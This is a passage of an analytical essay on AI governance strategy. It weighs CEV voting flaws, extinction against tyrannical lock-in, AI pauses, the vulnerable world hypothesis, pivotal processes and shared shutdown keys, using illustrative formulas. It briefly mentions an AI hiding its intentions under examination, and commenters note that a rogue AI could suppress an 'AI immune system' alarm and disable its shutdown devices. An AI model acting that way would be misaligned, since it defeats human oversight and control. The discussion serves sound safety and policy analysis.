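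Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows who gains most from this rule. Yudkowsky later simplified the example. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to put everyone else in Hell, and the other 99 per cent all want the same Heaven. For an ordinary person, Heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and Hell is worth −100. A random draw would then be worth

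(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the ordinary delegates would accept a deal in which the 1 per cent took every resource in the universe and merely promised not to hurt anyone.

Cederborg's own version is worse. Suppose the AI can devise a punishment worth −10,000. The random draw is now worth about −99, so ordinary delegates would prefer a certain punishment worth −50, half as bad as the original Hell. Fanatics who prefer a certain lesser punishment to a 1 per cent chance of the greatest one would agree, and the parliament would vote for it almost unanimously. Ordinary people will accept a worse deal as the AI gets better at devising punishments. People who want to hurt others have this advantage because causing extreme suffering is much easier than creating something equally good.

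Yudkowsky added a note to his article in 2023 accepting the criticism. He said the flaw was more than enough reason not to use the random draw, and that anyone who couldn't reliably spot it, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

Dropping the draw would still leave the risk of a cruel majority. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that does whatever a majority prefers. In ordinary politics, a 51 per cent majority that only mildly wanted to persecute the other 49 per cent would hold back for fear of civil war. With an all-powerful AI on its side, it would have nothing to fear. Cederborg suggests giving each person a kind of veto. The AI would ignore any wish about a person unless the wish showed concern for her well-being or she agreed to have it counted. The fanatics' wishes would then carry no weight, so they couldn't use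 them to threaten anyone.

The parliament example shows how partial success in alignment can be worse than failure. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to make anyone suffer, but the parliament's AI understands exactly what each person fears most and is working as its designers intended when it uses that knowledge. Nobody is likely to build this particular parliament now, and one reader of Cederborg's post doubted that a real superintelligence's goals would be so neat.

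### What if someone else takes our place?

An empty universe would be worth 0 on most views, but human extinction might not leave the universe empty. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, estimates that another species and aliens each have a roughly even chance of taking our place. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 75 per cent.

A permanent human regime would keep these successors out, which makes it worse by comparison. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0 and a good secure state is worth 1. A replacement civilisation would face dangers of its own, so suppose it is worth 0.4 on average. With a 75 per cent chance of a replacement, extinction is then worth 0.3. A regime worth 0.1 is now worse than extinction. Setting extinction at 0 again, as the formula requires, gives

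v = (0.1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = −0.29,

which is low enough to rule out the gamble in the running example.

This matters most for catastrophes that leave the Earth unoccupied, such as an engineered plague. But a rogue AI's civilisation might claim the space before any new species or aliens could. The value of an AI catastrophe would then depend mainly on what the AI did with the future, and Davidson and his critics disagree about that. If the AI would do nothing worthwhile, a value of 0 is about right.

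### Counting the living and the unborn

Someone who cares only about people alive now doesn't mind whether a regime settles other galaxies or keeps out aliens. To her, a catastrophe is bad because it kills those people, and a regime is bad only so far as it makes their lives shorter or worse. In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, a successful launch gives the average person about 1,400 more years instead of 40. If a strict ruler shared the new medicine and life under him was 80 per cent as good as in a free society, v would be 0.8. If he kept the medicine for his friends and left everyone else with 40 years, v would be about 0.03.

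For someone who counts everyone who will ever live, the first generation hardly affects the total. On this view, the mild ruler's v could be close to 0 if he kept humanity on one planet forever, however happy people were there. The table shows the break-even risk for several views, with everything else in the running example unchanged.

| View and regime | v | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count; the ruler shares long, fairly good lives | 0.8 | 26% |
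| Everyone counts; a comfortable regime keeps half the value | 0.5 | 20% |
| The running example | 0.1 | 10% |
| Everyone counts, on a linear view; humanity stays on one planet | about 0 | 8% |
| Everyone counts; extinction makes room for a replacement | −0.29 | none acceptable |
| Everyone counts; the regime causes vast suffering | −1 | none acceptable |

The table keeps the value of waiting, W, at 0.6 in every row, but people who disagree about v will often disagree about W too. Suppose someone counts only the living and thinks that refusing the gamble means never building superintelligence. She would value waiting at 40/1,400, or about 0.03. If she values a failed attempt the same, her break-even risk is about 96 per cent under the mild ruler and still above 90 per cent if v is −1. Someone who counts future generations can accept a much longer delay for a safer launch, so her W is higher,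 and she may refuse the gamble because of a regime that the first person would tolerate.

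## Would waiting, or moving in reversible steps, avoid these outcomes?

In the running example, waiting is worth 0.6, but people who decline the gamble still live in the acute risk period. They may find a safe exit later, but before they do, a catastrophe may happen or someone may set up a permanent bad regime.

Let g, h and m be the yearly rates at which a safe exit, a catastrophe and a bad lock-in arrive. Whichever arrives first decides the outcome. If the rates stay constant, each has a chance of arriving first equal to its share of the total. A safe exit is worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a bad lock-in v, so

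W = (g + mv)/(g + h + m).

With g at 0.75 per cent, h at 0.5 per cent and no lock-in, W is 0.6, as in the running example. Adding lock-in, with m at 0.25 per cent and v at 0.1, lowers W to about 0.52. If a failed attempt still leaves the world 0.1 worse off than waiting, W′ falls to 0.42, and the average value of surviving the gamble, A, falls to about 0.65. The break-even risk rises from about 10 to about 20 per cent, because the danger of lock-in now lowers the value of both choices.

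W depends only on the proportions among the three rates. If all three were ten times higher, W would be the same, but the average wait would fall from 67 years to under seven.

A pause in AI development should lower h, the yearly danger of catastrophe. Whether it also raises W depends on how it changes m and g. Suppose a strict ban cuts h from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. If the search for a safe exit continues at full speed, W rises from 0.52 to 0.70. But if the ban also stops most of that research and g falls to 0.25 per cent, W drops to 0.46 despite the lower h.

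### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some of them keep h high. Countries might sign an agreement and cheat in secret, or fight over accusations of cheating. Research might move to the least scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so when it ended, developers could suddenly train far more powerful systems than before, and nobody would have had experience living with the intermediate ones.

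Other items on the list raise m. Governments would probably exempt national security, which would move AI work from companies into the armed forces. Bostrom expects more destructive uses there, less public oversight, a greater risk of coups and perhaps less competent alignment work. To enforce the pause strictly, a government would also need a strong control apparatus, which could push society toward totalitarianism.

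A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, which would lower g to almost nothing. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, people think "not today" and postpone it again. This could happen even if everyone is consistent. If the decision-makers are always healthy and not very old, each new group has its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, so he worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

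In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett gives a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Past moratoriums have varied in how long they lasted. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that Germany announced after the 2011 Fukushima accident grew into a complete phase-out.

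Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. The main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that developers could supply proof of safety within decades if the law required it. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the jump in AI ability when it ends, so ending it also becomes more frightening.

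He then argues that only something like a global police state could keep such a pause going. A country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, though countries gain much less from those. Enforcement would also get harder each year. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms would shorten that time. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. At both rates together, the increase would be cancelled in about two years. To stop algorithmic progress, the police would have to suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

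Barnett says he would prefer even a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. He rejects a long pause partly because he thought the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and that GPT-4, then the leading model, handled human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. This part of his case is weaker now, given how AI systems have misbehaved since, but his argument about enforcement doesn't depend on it.

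One reader replied that worldwide totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, because people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett answered that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century. The reader seems right that the pause would most likely be given up first, but that doesn't support a long pause, because a pause that governments abandon under pressure leaves h where it was, or higher if developers have saved up chips and ideas.

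Another reader said that hardly anyone in the discussion wanted to stop all research. He wanted permanent restrictions on unsafe systems while other work continued, much as countries banned some nuclear tests but kept studying nuclear physics in laboratories. Barnett said he would accept good permanent rules if anyone knew how to write them. In the formula, a ban that leaves g unchanged is worth far more than one that doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of the wider 2023 debate, reports that participants who all thought AI was dangerous still couldn't agree on what "pause" meant. There was some agreement that governments would ban only the largest models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4.

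### How likely is tyranny if nobody gambles?

The figure of 0.25 per cent a year for bad lock-in is an illustration, and published estimates of lasting tyranny are much lower. In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours roughly estimated the chance over the next century or so at less than 1 per cent. Spread evenly over time, these estimates imply yearly rates of about 0.005 per cent and less than about 0.01 per cent.

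With m at 0.01 per cent, W returns to almost 0.6 and the break-even risk in the running example is about 11 per cent. But a planner who trusts such low estimates should also ask whether 20 per cent overstates the gamble's chance of bad lock-in. 80,000 Hours estimates that someone who tried to become a permanent dictator would have only a 5 per cent chance of success, even if the technology existed. If three-quarters of the gamble's lock-ins were failed attempts instead, the break-even risk would rise to about 18 per cent.

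Both estimates cover the whole future, including worlds in which someone gambles. Neither counts a comfortable society that wastes most of its potential, which is a bad lock-in but isn't totalitarian. Caplan also made his estimate long before anyone had AI that could do the work of soldiers or officials. A planner could therefore defend a higher m, but she would need an argument about AI, because the historical record of totalitarian states doesn't support a higher value.

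Caplan thinks some remedies for global risks are worse than the risks themselves. He describes a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doomsday lead to a world government, which then turns totalitarian. He explains in an earlier Econlib post (2005) that a totalitarian regime with free neighbours must either expose its future leaders to ideas that weaken their faith or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this choice because it would have no neighbours.

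One of his readers answered that a planned world government with a democratic constitution would be safer than one that grew out of conquest. Without foreign enemies, the reader argued, a would-be despot would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers. Another reader replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. 80,000 Hours shares Caplan's worry about capture but thinks the world may need strong international institutions to control dangerous technology. It says it isn't sure how to weigh that need against the risk of capture.

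Caplan also argues that history shows inaction is underrated, because few problems were as intolerable as they seemed at the time. That is a fair point about poverty, his main example, but a weaker one about extinction, because no one would be left to write the history if humanity had died out.

### The case for a stronger world order

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument on the other side. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and people can't put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, people would soon have destroyed cities.

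The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million would do so, that would be about 8,000 people. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

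He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. If it is true, h could rise during the wait even if AI development stopped completely, because a new technology in biology or weaponry could be the black ball.

General protection would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's activity and alerts an officer if it looks suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a black ball is a strong reason for such policing and governance, which must be weighed against the reasons against them. He doesn't conclude that the world should build the system. He warns that if a bad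 ideology or interest group captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", and says he has left most of the arguments against such powers out of the paper.

Maxwell Tabarrok replied in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) that dangerous technologies usually have antidotes. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered plague without anyone wearing a surveillance collar. He imagines an urn with one black ball and one white ball that neutralises it. People who draw one ball at a time get the black one first half the time, but they are safe if they draw both at once. Broad, fast research could therefore be less dangerous than slow research. He also thinks that regulation often slows the wrong people. If governments banned a cheap method of enriching uranium with lasers, peaceful companies such as GE and Hitachi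 would obey, but North Korea and Iran would not.

But inventing an antidote is much easier than getting it to everyone who needs it. One person can release a plague in an afternoon, while health services might need months to vaccinate billions. The problem is worse with AI, because the best antidote to a hostile superintelligence may be a friendly one, which nobody yet knows how to build. Tabarrok's argument is therefore a good reason to speed up defences, but it gives much weaker support for speeding up everything.

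Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance. If he is right, a strong world order would raise m and bring little benefit.

### Spreading the work over many institutions

Some writers look for ways to approach an exit without giving anyone power that others can't take back. Critch, who objects even to intending a pivotal act, proposes a *pivotal process* in which many companies and states each carry out part of a large change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which engineers would make the whole internet much more secure and connect it to devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI. If one organisation imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some companies might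 design the devices and each country might install them on its own territory.

Critch accepts Yudkowsky's point that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't end the acute risk period, but he concludes that no group should try to end it alone. He thinks a process is also more practical, since it changes the world piece by piece and causes less alarm.

A pivotal process should lower b, because no participant would control the whole system. It would probably also raise f and lower s, because any participant could delay or leave, but a failure should do less damage because nobody has attacked anyone. Suppose b falls from 20 to 5 per cent, s falls from 50 to 40, f rises from 30 to 55, and failures leave the world no worse than waiting. With W at 0.52, the break-even risk is 25 per cent, compared with 20 for the original plan, so the process is better even though it succeeds less often. If s fell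 to 25 per cent and f rose to 70, the break-even risk would be only about 16 per cent, and the original plan would be better.

Rob Bensinger, objecting in the discussion beneath Critch's essay, predicted that once some group learns how to build AGI, an AI will destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process finishes first. Careful projects are already slower than careless ones, so he thinks any unnecessary step could be fatal. If he is right, h jumps once a group learns how to build AGI, and a stalled process leaves a world worth far less than 0.52.

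Another commenter thought that focusing on pivotal acts makes people overlook small changes that add up, such as persuading 20 per cent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If a fifth of the remaining developers were persuaded every year, about two-thirds would be on board after five years and nearly 90 per cent after ten. That would greatly reduce the danger if it comes from how developers behave on average, but not if a single reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

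Commenters pointed out that the immune system would have to process huge amounts of data with constantly updated software, which would make it hard to protect from the AI it was meant to detect. A rogue AI might suppress the alarm until it had disabled the pulse devices. A false alarm could be just as dangerous if the suspected computers were in China or Russia and those governments had never agreed to the system.

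### Pauses that expire unless someone renews them

MacAskill suggests starting with a pause short enough for one country to manage alone. When AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the leading country would stop frontier development for a month. Its leaders may then see that they need another month, and perhaps several more after that. They would make each decision with more information and better AI advice than anyone has now. He proposes the same approach for a constitution to govern a world with AGI. Representatives of every country would have a month to write one, and if that was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year while they kept negotiating.

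Renewable pauses should raise s and lower f, because some attempts that would have failed for lack of time would now have enough. Their effect on b depends on how the renewals work. If the pause must be renewed by a vote every month, and each vote has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the pause has a 31 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 9 per cent chance of lasting two. If each new term is instead twice as long as the one before, the pause needs only five votes to last more than five years, and it has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five.

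Longer terms make the pause more useful, but they are also how temporary rulers reach lock-in escape velocity. One reader of MacAskill's post argued that if each of the constitutions lasts longer than the one before, the world may be sliding into lock-in, whether or not anyone is deliberating more. The reader also saw no clear reason for the pauses to lengthen, because the people deciding might change their minds in either direction.

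Another reader thought people who want fast progress would oppose a one-month pause once they heard it could become a very long one. He didn't think advocates should hide that possibility, but he expected that being open about it would make a coalition harder to build.

Governments could put an expiry date on other emergency powers too, such as the right to inspect data centres or shut down projects. Supporters of such a power would then have to win a vote to keep it. This should lower b but also raise f, because the power may lapse while the danger remains. It also works only if somebody outside the inspectorate can enforce the date, because an agency with the only effective AI forces could ignore it.

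Repealing a law doesn't necessarily undo what people got used to under it. Barnett mentions that East Germans are still much more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. He fears that the distrust and corruption caused by a long, harshly enforced pause could also outlast it.

### Sharing the keys

A government could limit who can use a power instead of how long it lasts. In his paper on vulnerable worlds, Bostrom suggests *structured transparency* for surveillance, in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Cryptography and machine learning could enforce some of these limits automatically.

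Suppose five countries each hold a key to a system that can shut down dangerous AI projects. Each has a 30 per cent chance of falling under the influence of a would-be world dictator, and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to act in a real emergency. If these chances are independent, the result depends heavily on how many keys a shutdown requires.

| Keys required | Chance the dictator gets control | Chance the system works in an emergency |
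|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring four of the five keys looks like a good compromise. Sharing control lowers b sharply at first, but requiring all five keys raises f a great deal and lowers b only slightly more. This depends on the keys being independent, and they may not be. A frightening attack or a popular ideology could sway all five countries at once, and a single software flaw could give one hacker every key.

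### Strong enough to work, weak enough to undo

All these proposals have the same problem. A government that wants to race can abandon an arrangement that is easy to undo, and the danger returns, but if nobody can undo the arrangement, whoever controls it may rule for ever. Bostrom describes this problem for an international ban on advanced AI, where strict global enforcement could lead to a permanent ban or a totalitarian system, while loose enforcement would leave AI to secret programmes and the least cooperative states.

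The formula for W gives a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose g stays at 0.75 per cent and, without any agreement, h is 0.5 per cent and m is 0.25 per cent. A loose agreement cuts h to 0.35 per cent and leaves m unchanged, while a strict one cuts h to 0.1 per cent but doubles m to 0.5 per cent.

| | W if v is 0.5 | W if v is 0.1 | W if v is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
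| Loose agreement | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Strict agreement | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Someone who expects a mild regime should want strict enforcement, but someone who expects a cruel one should prefer the loose agreement to no agreement, and no agreement to the strict one. People who agree about every probability can therefore still disagree about how strict the agreement should be.

One answer is to build a strong system but leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom would use it only against acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as mass murder. The danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", is that a later government could use the system for repression even if its builders never meant it to. He still sees a case for building early. A black ball might leave only hours or days to respond, and a careful project started in calm times could prevent a harsher one started in a panic.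 That is plausible if the safeguards survive the panic. If they don't, a tyrant could take over a system that would otherwise have taken several more years to build.

He also suggests starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. Such measures are easier to reverse than general surveillance, but each protects against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

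MacAskill answers that nobody needs to settle the strength of the arrangement in advance, because people can start with a weak one and strengthen it as they learn more. This would work well if the danger grew slowly and visibly. But even then, the history of nuclear weapons is discouraging. Bostrom points out that both superpowers accepted for decades that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament.

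The most modest proposal, a temporary pause in large training runs, may be the easiest to reverse. Bostrom thinks the American and Chinese governments might both pause for a fixed period if their projects are level when dangerous systems are about to appear. Inspectors could check that the biggest AI centres were idle. The agreement would need no world government and would leave little time for secret projects to catch up. Like any way out of the trust dilemma, it would require each side to believe that the other was probably complying. It would mainly lower r, the immediate risk of catastrophe, and would raise s only if researchers could solve important safety problems during the pause.

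A company acting alone has less time to pause. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and a pause that uses up this lead ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause would therefore be very short, with almost no risk of lock-in. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models to improve AI is much shorter than that lead, and would probably leave s, b and f almost unchanged.
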